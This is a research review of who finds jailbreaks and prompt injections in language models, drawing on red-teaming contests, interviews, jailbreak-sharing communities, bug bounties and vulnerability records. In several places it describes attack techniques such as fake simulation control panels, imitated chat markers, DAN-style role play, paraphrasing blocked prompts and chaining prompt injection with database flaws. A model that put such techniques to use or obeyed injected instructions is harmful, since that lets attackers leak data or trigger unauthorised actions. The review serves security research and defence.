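Lakera's Gandalf is also a public password game. Its players have to get past both written instructions and various classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text), according to Abdelnabi and colleagues. The AI Village has also held public red-teaming challenges at the DEF CON hacker convention since 2023. Dziemian and colleagues list these challenges among the efforts that have together produced millions of attack attempts.

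Players of the Immersive Labs game sent an average of about nine messages each, roughly what a curious visitor might try. In the later contests, people averaged more than 500 attempts. Anyone who makes that many attempts is a fairly practised attacker by the end, whatever they knew at the start.

The success rates are much harder to compare. HackAPrompt's two rates, 7.7% and 83.2%, come from the same contest and differ mostly because the prompts people submitted for scoring were ones they had already seen work. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% when they count user sessions, but dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. None of these percentages is the share of people who can break a model. A 1% rate could mean that everyone succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that one contestant in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. Among the contest figures in the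 table, only those from Immersive Labs are shares of people.

### From the easiest target to the hardest

Success fell sharply as targets got harder. In the Immersive Labs game, 88% of players beat at least one level but about 1.6% beat all ten, partly because some players gave up. HackAPrompt contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers believed they had written robust prompts. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input, though the organisers and many contestants still thought it could be solved.

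In the email contest, about 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant call the sending tool correctly, but only about 3,000 of them also evaded the defences. Contestants needed five to six times as many attempts against a second language model that checked incoming emails for attacks as they did against text classifiers.

The attacks that worked also differed by target. Phi-3 was vulnerable to direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini needed a cover story that fitted the task it was doing. One successful email used no technical tricks, and any office worker could have written it. It was a chatty note from "Nate", who said that the boss was yelling at him, asked for a confirmation email to go out at once and offered pizza and beer in return. The top-ranked teams, by contrast, often imitated the hidden markers that separate a user's words from the model's, mixed several languages or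 disguised individual characters.

The 2026 paper has the clearest comparison between models. Contestants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios counted and Claude in 13 of them. The platform hid the models' names, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers, so the difference probably isn't due to people avoiding the models with the best reputations.

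Even so, a 0.5% success rate does not make a model safe. At that rate, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success against a strong model instead of 12. That is enough to discourage someone casually trying an idea, but the average contestant made 585 attempts. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

Beating a weak model was also poor evidence that someone could beat a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but Zou and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier with different models. Someone who can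 break the strongest model can therefore often break the rest with the same text, but practising only on weak models may teach little that helps with strong ones.

These results are for models from 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026. Gray Swan has also started a three-week public bug bounty with large prizes that targets agent software in use.

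### How much the top contestants account for

Dziemian and colleagues report that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, with a few skilled participants having a disproportionate influence on the results. Pareto distributions vary in steepness, so we can't tell from the term alone whether the top ten contestants had a quarter of the successes or three-quarters.

To find reusable attacks, the researchers searched the successful ones for groups of nearly identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios. They found five such groups, and a different person wrote all the attacks in each of four of them. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one contestant, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, either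 because they had the same idea independently or because they already knew the technique.

One person with a good template can produce dozens of successes. The overall success curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose suddenly when participants discovered such templates.

Some of the top contestants' lead may be due to persistence, as in the experiment with novices and experts, and contest rules can widen that lead. Gray Swan's 2025 contest gave prizes for the total number of successes, so anyone with a working template had good reason to try it on every scenario and model. To separate skill from persistence, the organisers would have to publish each contestant's success rate and number of attempts, ideally for first attempts on a new target.

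Some discoveries in HackAPrompt depended on specific knowledge and had little to do with persistence. ChatGPT tended to add unwanted words after the required phrase, which made an attack fail. One team understood the model's text limit well enough to realise that a message thousands of words long would leave room for only a very short answer, and leaderboard scores rose considerably after that. In another challenge, the software put a backslash before every character the contestant typed, which broke English words into separate letters. Some contestants who knew some Chinese got around this by writing in it, because a single Chinese character can carry a whole unit of meaning.

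Organisers recorded backgrounds mostly for winners. Four HackAPrompt winners became co-authors of the paper, with affiliations at the Technical University of Sofia, the University of Milan, New York University and the University of Arizona. The leading teams had also built their own software for sharing and testing prompts. The email contest's winners also became co-authors of its paper, which lists affiliations including the security companies Trend Micro and SK Shieldus. Some of the winners probably work in security, but without the same information about the people who lost, we can't tell whether professionals won because they were better or because many professionals entered. Zou and colleagues call their contestants "expert red-teamers" in a figure caption, although the contest was open to the public and the paper gives no data on their experience.

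### Players who copy each other

Data from Tensor Trust show how much contestants copy one another's attacks. The game showed every player the full text of the attacks on their account and whether each had worked. Chen and colleagues found that when an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time. For comparable attacks that were circulating at the same time but hadn't reached the player, the figure was 0.03%.

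Copied attacks, meaning those a player had received before first using them, also worked better. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for attacks that the player was the first to use. Copied attacks made up 8.9% of the attacks in the analysis but 23.2% of the successful hijacks, which are attacks that made the model grant access directly. Selection explains part of this advantage, since players mostly copied attacks they had seen work.

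Toyer and colleagues observed the same process across the whole game. Over nine weeks, players moved from asking directly to a popular role play in which the model played a talking door, and then to a rare word that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled strangely. Someone outside the game had already written about that word, and its use spread among players once some discovered that it helped. Counting successes in such a game greatly overstates how many people could have found the attacks themselves.

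However, only six of the 3,244 attacking players made their first attack with a text they had received. Reuse was concentrated among players who already attacked often. Players with no attacks in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one, while for players with 50 or more attacks the difference was 17.4 points. At least in this game, access to working attacks mainly helped people who were already motivated.

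Defenders also learned, changing their defences after 78% of the breaches whose victims returned within a week. Where a comparison was possible, the success rate of similar attacks against the victim then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to their success rate against other players. A copied attack therefore works less often once its target adapts, but it can still work on other targets. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the email contest on models that hadn't been targets, 58% succeeded on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini.

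### What the contests leave out

People who enter a hacking contest are more interested in hacking than the average person. HackAPrompt held office hours on a chat server for prompt enthusiasts, and Gray Swan designed its platform for security researchers. The results therefore probably overstate what a random member of the public would achieve. But the prize money was small for professionals, at about $86 per participant in each of the two Gray Swan contests and about $13 in HackAPrompt, so specialists who can earn more elsewhere may have stayed away.

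The contests also removed much of the risk and guesswork. Contestants in the email game knew which defences they were facing, learned which steps of an attack had worked and were not penalised for failed attempts, whereas someone who sends a commercial chatbot 500 suspicious messages may lose their account. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off the extra filters that some normally run alongside their models, so their contest tested the resistance of the models themselves rather than of the full products.

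The information given to contestants made a particularly large difference for indirect injection. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. These figures do not show that indirect attacks are easier in practice, because the platform gave contestants a place to put the text, which is the hard part. Contestants in the following contest could also read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools an agent has and get the text into something the agent reads. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

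Success in a contest is sometimes luck. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. Many of the attacks in the 2026 paper also failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. One success may be all an attacker needs, but it doesn't necessarily mean they have found a repeatable flaw.

The early contests deliberately set harmless goals. The HackAPrompt organisers chose a fixed phrase as the target because a computer could check for it and because they didn't want contestants to produce dangerous material. Players could see at once whether a password was correct or the phrase had appeared, so these games, like the fake-news experiment, didn't test knowledge of a harmful subject. The Gray Swan scenarios, which included leaking medical records and making unauthorised purchases, were closer to real harm, but the organisers wrote the success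 criteria and the agents' tools were often simulated. Contestants didn't have to choose a victim, move stolen money or avoid the police.

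## Interviews with finders and studies of their online communities

Interviews reach far fewer attackers than contests do, but they let researchers ask about education, jobs and ways of working. Contest organisers usually know what their players typed but not who they were. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They did the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models yet, so most interviewees had to work out their methods themselves or learn them from one another.

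### Who the interviewees were

The researchers first approached the people most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaking online, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The pool seems to have been small. One interviewee thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active. The researchers stopped after 28 interviews because further ones were adding little new information.

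The paper lists each person's highest level of education, which gives these totals:

| Highest education reported | People |
|---|---|
| PhD | 8 |
| Master's or other graduate degree | 6 |
| Bachelor's degree or "college graduate" | 8 |
| "College", with no further detail | 1 |
| No degree (two with high school, one college dropout, one self-taught) | 4 |
| Not given | 1 |

Half of the interviewees had a graduate degree, a much higher share than in the general population. Their jobs ranged from research scientist and penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) to artist and inventory worker on a cannabis farm. Of the 25 job titles in the paper, 17 are in software, engineering, security or research. To protect people's identities, the paper lists job titles separately from education data, so we can't tell which jobs the people with graduate degrees held.

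Nearly all the interviewees were men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who weren't men, and eight did not agree to an interview. They suggest that they found fewer women in the first place because women tend to report less interest in tinkering with technology, but that wouldn't explain why so many of those they found did not agree. They don't report how many men refused, so we don't know whether eight out of twelve was unusual.

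### What the interviewees thought skill consisted of

Most interviewees said they worked by trial and error. One compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Another liked to call prompts spells and models demons, because it reminded him that he was mixing things without knowing why some worked. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should.

The more experienced finders, however, didn't guess at random. One said much of the skill lay in quickly judging which techniques would work. He wrote to a model as if to a diligent person with a high-school education who couldn't ask questions, then looked for problems in the reply and worked back from them to fix his wording. Inie and colleagues conclude that intuition and experience are essential, and compare writing prompts to a craft.

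Some interviewees had developed a feel for language through other activities. One had done improvisational comedy and treated his exchanges with models as performances for an online audience.

Most interviewees who weren't professional red-teamers estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. These estimates are from memory and leave out the hours people had already spent getting to know the models.

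Sharing techniques mattered at least as much as individual talent. One interviewee had written a blog post full of jailbreaks and insisted that most of them were other people's work. Another told an acquaintance how to inject instructions into a website that generated illustrated children's stories. That explanation was enough for the acquaintance to repeat the attack and get the site to produce pictures of people having their heads cut off.

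Professionals learned from the hobbyists too. A member of a company red team said his team had first used an academic framework for attacking machine-learning systems. When the systems began to produce text instead of numbers, the team went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. This is probably the best evidence in the interviews that existing expertise gave people little advantage, because he had that expertise and found it didn't help much.

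### Why people did it

Curiosity and fun were the most common motives. One person described getting stuck for an hour or two trying variations on something he had never meant to try. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted to show that safeguards fail as soon as a clever opponent attacks them, so that the head of OpenAI wouldn't believe he had the technology under control.

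Interviewees also had more practical motives. Some did this work for a living, and one admitted that he wanted a job doing it. Others enjoyed the attention. A post in which ChatGPT had rewritten a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people.

None of the interviewees said they wanted to do harm, and the paper's definition of red teaming excludes malicious attacks. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about the motives of attackers in general. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview, and they chose interviewees who had published their jailbreaks, which criminals have good reason to avoid doing.

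### Twelve strategies and 35 techniques

Inie and colleagues sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies, each with one or more techniques, under five headings.

| Heading | Strategies | What the attacker does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | Writes in code or an encoding, tries to override earlier instructions, or changes the tone of the request | 15 |
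| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Distracts the model, asks for slightly more each time, or brings out bias with innocent-sounding questions | 5 |
| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | Describes a setting, such as an imaginary computer, in which the usual rules don't apply | 3 |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres; re-storying; role play | Asks for a poem or a game, redirects a story already under way, or gives the model a character | 7 |
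| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Asks again until the answer changes, or asks the model itself how to word the request | 5 |

By a rough count, ten of the 35 techniques require some knowledge of computing, such as how encodings work or how a model splits text into units. The other 25 require only an idea and the ability to put it into words. This fits the view that most people could at least attempt these attacks.

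The list doesn't show which techniques worked best, because the researchers recorded what people said they did and didn't measure success. A professional red-teamer said he couldn't recall his team ever failing to make a model misbehave, but he was describing 2022 models. By the time the paper appeared, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. One interviewee expected that attacks exploiting uncertainty about what is appropriate would outlast blunt commands to ignore instructions, because they would be harder for developers to fix.

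### Whether the barrier is as low as the paper claims

Inie and colleagues write that the barrier to entry has become low because an attacker needs only natural language. Nanna Inie, the lead author, went further, telling the news site PsyPost that "anyone with a computer and a decent command of written language" can hack any LLM, and that traditional cybersecurity experts had very little advantage (Dolan 2025, *LLM red teamers*).

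The interviews can't establish this because the researchers looked for the most visible experts, whose success doesn't show how many other people could learn to jailbreak a model. To test the claim, the researchers would have needed people who had tried and failed, or who had only just started. One interviewee did challenge friends and family to get forbidden answers out of a model, which Inie and colleagues take as a sign of how much the barrier has changed. But the paper doesn't report whether the friends and family succeeded.

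Four prominent finders in the sample had no degree, which shows that a degree isn't necessary, but technical knowledge may still be. One of the two interviewees whose education ended with high school had evidently learned a good deal about computing. He explained how certain character sequences can make a model treat the user's input as finished, and he predicted that attackers would eventually replace English with precise instructions that exploit the way models process text.

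The interviewees' 14 graduate degrees don't show that finding flaws takes an advanced education, either. Academics and engineers were among the first people with a professional interest in these models, and many were already discussing them online, where the researchers looked for interviewees. They would be overrepresented in such a sample even if education made no difference.

The claim that anyone can hack any LLM is more convincing if it is only about getting started. Anyone who can write can try a role play, and in 2022 it often worked. But the interviewees also described intuition that took a long time to build, which suggests a large gap between a first success and reliable success. The claim also looks too strong for the best-defended models of 2026, at least for the most dangerous requests. FAR.AI's automated search, for instance, failed to find a universal jailbreak for two of them.

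### Who posts jailbreaks

Interviews with a few prominent people can't show how many others are doing the same thing. For a wider view, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, servers on the chat platform Discord and websites that collect prompts. Users or the researchers had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

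In total, 803 accounts shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of them did so only once. Another 28 kept collecting and improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most prolific account, on Discord, posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each group contributed. The estimate covers the 1,324 jailbreaks from sources with account data and assumes that people who shared once shared a single prompt.

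| Type of account | Accounts | Jailbreaks shared |
|---|---|---|
| Shared once | 632 (79%) | 632 (48%) |
| Active for more than 100 days | 28 (3%) | About 250 (19%) |
| All others | 143 (18%) | About 440 (33%) |

The long-active accounts contributed a disproportionately large share of the jailbreaks, but they didn't dominate. Nearly half of the jailbreaks came from people who shared only one. Some sources were much more concentrated, such as a Discord server where three accounts had posted all 61 jailbreaks.

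Shen and colleagues infer that most people who share jailbreaks are amateurs. This is plausible, and they note that comments under such posts are often about whether the prompt works at all. But someone who posts only once isn't necessarily an amateur. A security professional might share a single discovery, and one person might use several accounts.

### Whether a few authors write most of the jailbreaks that work

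The person who posts a jailbreak may also not be the one who invented it. Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they call "communities" although the members are prompts rather than people. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller groups on average involved two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

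One of the large groups consists of DAN ("do anything now"), an early role-play prompt, and its close variants. Dozens of people can post versions of a prompt that only one person, or a handful, invented. Fewer people therefore probably invent prompts than post them, but the study doesn't trace each group back to its inventor.

The study tested how well the prompts worked by combining five from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade its models to answer. On GPT-3.5, 37 of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time, and 15 succeeded more than 95% of the time. Some of the questions were fairly harmless, such as requests for legal opinions, and GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of all the questions on average with no jailbreak. Even so, many jailbreaks that anyone could copy from a website in 2023 clearly worked.

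Shen and colleagues reported these results by group of prompts, not by author, so we don't know whether a few authors wrote most of the jailbreaks that worked. That seems possible, since most of the reusable templates in Gray Swan's 2025–26 contest came from one person each. On a forum, though, anyone can copy a good template and change it.

### How jailbreaks spread

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. But from September 2023, at least three-quarters of new jailbreaks came from the websites. Shen and colleagues think people had begun to package jailbreaks with models as a ready-made service. Users of such a service don't need to find a jailbreak or even recognise a good one.

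Some finders tried to keep their prompts from spreading. One group of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found that people on Discord had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Public collections therefore probably miss some of the best prompts, or include them only after they have lost some of their value.

OpenAI also responded with an update in November 2023, after which about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. However, the researchers could revive the most effective prompts by changing a few words. Changing 5% of the words raised the success rate from 48% to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. Getting a blocked jailbreak past this defence therefore took little more skill than paraphrasing a paragraph.

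For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues built a program that searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter/X and security forums between January and May 2025 and kept 198 distinct prompts. Discord supplied 43% of these, Reddit 31%, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) 18% and security forums 8%, which leaves none for Twitter/X. Yet the people interviewed in 2022 had named Twitter as one of the main places where they shared jailbreaks. The shares depend on which servers and forums the program searched, so they are only a rough guide to where people post.

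Gasmi and colleagues then tested each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, with rates from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Publicly shared jailbreaks had probably become less reliable since 2023, but these numbers can't show by how much. The high success rates from 2023 are for prompts from the 11 largest groups, whereas Gasmi and colleagues tested every prompt they had collected. Some of the alterations, such as translation or encoding, may also have ruined prompts that worked in their original form.

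Altering prompts to add psychological pressure, such as appeals to emotion or authority, worked better than disguising them technically. This fits the interviewees' belief that a feel for language matters more than knowledge of computing. But a program applied the same ready-made alterations to every prompt, so the result doesn't show how much a persuasive person could add.

Gasmi and colleagues also gave each prompt a risk score out of 100. None scored above 47, and they conclude that really severe threats are rare in public forums. The score gives equal weight to how much harm a prompt could do, how sophisticated it is and how widely people have adopted it, so a simple, dangerous prompt that few people know about would get a modest score. People who have a powerful jailbreak may also keep it to themselves, as some Discord users did in 2023.

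### From hobby to research field

Professional red-teamers from different companies already had an invitation-only chat group in early 2023. Since then, red teaming has also become an academic speciality. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing models. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, one was an undergraduate and one was a high-school student. They worked in eight countries, most often the United States, Singapore and South Korea.

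The two studies recruited participants in different ways, so comparing them doesn't show that computer scientists have replaced the artists and hobbyists. Inie and colleagues looked for people who were active on social media, while Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched for published datasets and papers, and would presumably have found mostly researchers in any year. The 2026 study also includes few people from companies, since only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part. It documents a new profession alongside the hobby.

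The newer group has a different idea of what skill is. Twenty of the 22 see red teaming as a search problem, in which the aim is to explore an enormous space of possible prompts efficiently. They talked about success rates, variety and the cost of sending thousands of queries. The interviewees of 2022 would have considered rewriting prompts central to the skill, but one postdoctoral researcher in the newer group said he didn't much like work that was all about that, because it contributed little technically.

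Academic researchers may also overlook flaws that a patient amateur would find. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single-message attacks, even though several pointed out that a model may refuse a request at first and grant it later in a conversation. Gradual escalation was a standard technique among the hobbyists.

None of the 22 reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, and some saw this as a problem. One said that only professionals could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another said that jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem, because the answers can be wrong or fictional.

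Researchers continue to learn from amateurs. One interviewee became interested in the subject after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another, in South Korea, studied an online community whose anonymous members discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot.

### People the studies miss

We still lack basic facts about finders. The 2025 paper gives people's ages only as groups numbered 1 to 5, without explaining the numbers, and it doesn't give their countries. Some of the employers are in the United States, Canada, Ireland and Israel, but we don't know where the people who had no employer or didn't want to name one are based. Shen and colleagues chose not to try to identify the people behind the accounts, so we don't know their ages, countries or training either.

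Language also limits which communities get studied. The 14 sources that Shen and colleagues searched did not include the Korean community. They chose their Discord servers by searching for the keyword "ChatGPT", so they could easily have missed communities that focus on other chatbots.

The largest gap in this research is the lack of data on people who never post. In 2023 the Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts there, about 1.4% of members. Their method will have missed prompts in unusual formats, and some members were probably only curious. Others may have used the jailbreaks regularly, or found new ones and told nobody. People who report flaws privately to a bug bounty are also missing from the Reddit data.

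Records of ordinary chatbot conversations could fill part of this gap, because they include people who would never join a forum. One of the researchers in the 2026 study used such records. An automated filter picked out suspicious messages, and a second one kept those that had drawn a harmful reply. Researchers can use this method to learn how often ordinary users get past a model's safeguards and what they write when they do, but not what those users know about computing or whether they came up with the wording themselves.

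## What flaw databases, bug bounties and severity scores record

People who report flaws privately are hard to find through forums or interviews, but their reports sometimes leave a public record. For ordinary software, a researcher has used these records to count tens of thousands of finders. The records for language models are much patchier, partly because jailbreaks don't fit the system the software industry built for bugs in code.

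### How a flaw gets a public number

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how people normally disclose flaws in ordinary software. The finder first reports the flaw to the vendor directly, through a coordinating body or through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. The vendor then commonly has 90 days to prepare a fix before the details become public. An organisation authorised by the CVE Program gives the flaw a CVE number, its standard public identifier. Microsoft, Apple and Google issue numbers for their own products. If a vendor can't issue numbers or doesn't respond, the finder can get one from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation.

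Some flaws in LLM products go through this process. EchoLeak, an injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE number in 2025. Jailbreaks of the model itself fit the process less well.

A CVE number helps people who run a piece of software check whether they have the faulty version and install the fix. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, because the developer changes the model or its filters on its own servers. It is also hard to decide what counts as a separate jailbreak. The 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected fell into 131 groups of similar wording, so an issuer could justify assigning 1,405 numbers, 131, or just a few for the underlying weaknesses. A jailbreak may also work one day and fail the next, even though nobody has fixed anything.

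People who find jailbreaks therefore depend on whatever channel the developer offers. Anthropic has two, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is tightly closed. Its programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers attributes the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk, citing the US government's reported suspension of access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. If so, some of the most dangerous jailbreaks may be the least publicly documented.

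### What the public lists contain

Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty for AI models, publishes some of the jailbreaks it receives. In November 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* showed 92 reports and hid another 796, about 90% of the total. 0DIN sells access to the hidden reports, and its customers can see reports hundreds of days before the public. One entry near the top of the November list covered Grok 2 and Grok 3, which xAI had long since replaced.

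The first ten entries in November and ten that 0DIN listed in May are all about models' responses, not application flaws. Six of the May entries are about DALL-E 3, an image generator, and the other 14 entries are about other models. None of the 20 names the finder, gives a CVE number or states what the finder needed to know.

Most of the techniques described disguise a forbidden request as academic, technical or office work. This seems to take imagination and sometimes the vocabulary of a chemist or a programmer, but no knowledge of how models work inside. However, the descriptions don't include how many disguises the finder tried first, so a technique that looks simple may have taken weeks to find.

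0DIN's labels are also unreliable for counting types of flaw. All ten May entries describe a "guardrail jailbreak" but are filed under prompt injection, while four of the November entries describe a prompt injection but are filed under jailbreak.

Records of flaws in LLM software look very different. GitHub publishes security advisories about open-source packages. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm" and "openai" and found 295. After checking what each package did, they excluded 35 advisories about packages unrelated to LLMs. Two people then independently sorted a random sample of 100 of the remaining 260 into OWASP's ten categories of risk for LLM applications.

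The most common category, at 44%, was the supply chain, meaning risks from the models, data and software components that an application depends on. Excessive agency, in which an application gives a model more power than is safe, came to 20%, and prompt injection to 18%. Of the advisories, 37% belonged to more than one category.

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding error specific to LLM systems. Across all 295 advisories, the most common weakness was code injection, which lets an attacker insert code that the program then runs. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation came next. In unsafe deserialisation, a program loads data from an untrusted source in a format that can carry instructions.

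Since GitHub's advisories cover software packages, all of these flaws are in the software around the model, even the 18% that involve prompt injection. Those attacks use text that manipulates the model, but the damage also depends on what the software lets the model do. GitHub's standard fields don't mark whether an LLM is involved, so the researchers had to search by keyword and classify the flaws by hand. For example, one flaw in the package spacy-llm is correctly labeled as code injection, but the label doesn't show that an attacker could reach the faulty code through a prompt template.

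The study didn't record who found the flaws or how much skill they needed. Someone could often gather the names, since Mosk reports that open-source projects credit people in their advisories. Skill is harder to determine. A person who finds an unsafe deserialisation flaw has presumably read some code, but an advisory may not show whether the work took an hour or a month.

An earlier study, *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), analysed 529 flaws from 2023 and 2024 in 75 LLM projects. It placed 42.7% in the "model layer" and 50.3% in the "application layer". These figures are easy to misread because the model layer is the software that trains, compresses and serves models. It includes bugs in a program that loads a model's weights, but not prompts that make the model misbehave. Wang and colleagues left out jailbreaks on purpose because they thought other researchers had concentrated on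 them and neglected the software.

The AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue of failures in AI systems, is broader still. Its categories include bias and poor performance as well as security, so a count of its entries wouldn't be a count of security flaws.

| Record | Flaws examined | In the model's own responses | In the surrounding software | Finder | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
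| 0DIN, two lists from 2026 | 20 | All | None | Not named | Not stated |
| Shifat and colleagues, GitHub advisories | 100 | None alone; 18% involve prompt injection | All | Not collected, though advisories often give credit | Not collected |
| Wang and colleagues, LLM projects | 529 | None; jailbreaks excluded | All | Not among the features they classified | Not among the features they classified |

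These shares reflect what each collection accepts, so they can't show whether jailbreaks or application flaws are more common. 0DIN lists jailbreaks that people submitted to a bounty, and GitHub lists flaws in packages.

Severity ratings differ just as much. By a rough count, 65% of the 295 GitHub advisories are rated high or critical, whereas all 20 0DIN entries are rated low. The two scales differ, and 0DIN may keep its most serious reports for customers, so the gap is weak evidence that jailbreaks matter less.

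### Who gets paid

Money affects which flaws people report. Of the 597 flaws that Wang and colleagues examined before their final check, 397 (66%) came from huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software.

Bug bounties often pay nothing for jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT accepted ordinary bugs but excluded jailbreaks, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). The programme could pay someone for finding a hole in ChatGPT's login page, but not for getting the model to write malware.

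Sources disagree about whether Anthropic pays researchers in its open programme, which runs on HackerOne, a company that manages bug reports for other firms. El lado del mal calls the programme a bug bounty and says researchers get rewards through HackerOne. AI Frontiers says it is unpaid. Anthropic doesn't mention money in its announcement inviting people to submit jailbreaks, so AI Frontiers is probably right.

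Microsoft and Google thank outside researchers by name in their security advisories. Mosk used these acknowledgements, but his categories don't separate people who found flaws in AI products from people who found flaws in Windows or Chrome.

Bounty hunters can also earn more by combining a model flaw with an application flaw. In *Introduction to hacking LLM applications to steal crown jewels shiny rocks*, a post for the bounty company Bugcrowd, Dawson advises them to use prompt injection as a first step towards exploiting well-known weaknesses in web applications. For example, a shop's assistant might be able to look up orders in a database. Getting it to ignore its instructions may be worth little on its own, but if the software doesn't check the database commands the assistant writes, the same injection could expose every customer's orders.

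Dawson's list of things to study includes how models split text into units, how applications display a model's output, and how programs load stored data. Most beginners know little of this, so bounties may reward people with security experience even when the injection itself is simple. But Dawson is one professional giving advice on the website of a company that needs bounty hunters, so the post doesn't show what the typical paid finder knows.

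Companies that sell testing have a similar interest in advertising large communities of testers. In a press release, Gray Swan (2026), which sells private evaluations to AI developers, claims more than 23,000 red-teamers but doesn't say how many have found a flaw or were active recently. Far fewer people entered the two Gray Swan contests covered earlier. A membership figure like this one is an upper limit on how many members have found flaws, and the true number is probably much lower.

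### What severity scores measure

Several severity scoring systems account for difficulty in some way. They were designed to help developers decide which flaws to fix first, so difficulty mostly means how hard a flaw is to use rather than how hard it is to find.

The standard score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current version, one of its ratings, attack complexity, is high when an attacker has to get around a defence built into the target, such as one that shuffles the layout of a program's memory, and low otherwise. Other ratings cover whether the attacker needs an account and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Scorers assume the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses, so the score leaves out the work of finding them. A flaw that took an expert a year to find can have low attack complexity if the finished attack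 works every time.

0DIN scores jailbreaks with its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* explains that the score reflects a technique's severity, flexibility and real-world impact, so it doesn't measure the finder's skill. Entries on 0DIN's public list also show a "max score", which is 100 for five of the ten November entries, even though 0DIN rates all five as low in severity. A high max score doesn't mean that a flaw is severe or that it was hard to find.

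The two frameworks for hacking-related jailbreaks come closer to measuring expertise. They appeared after an episode described in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in which Amazon researchers allegedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and the US government responded with export controls.

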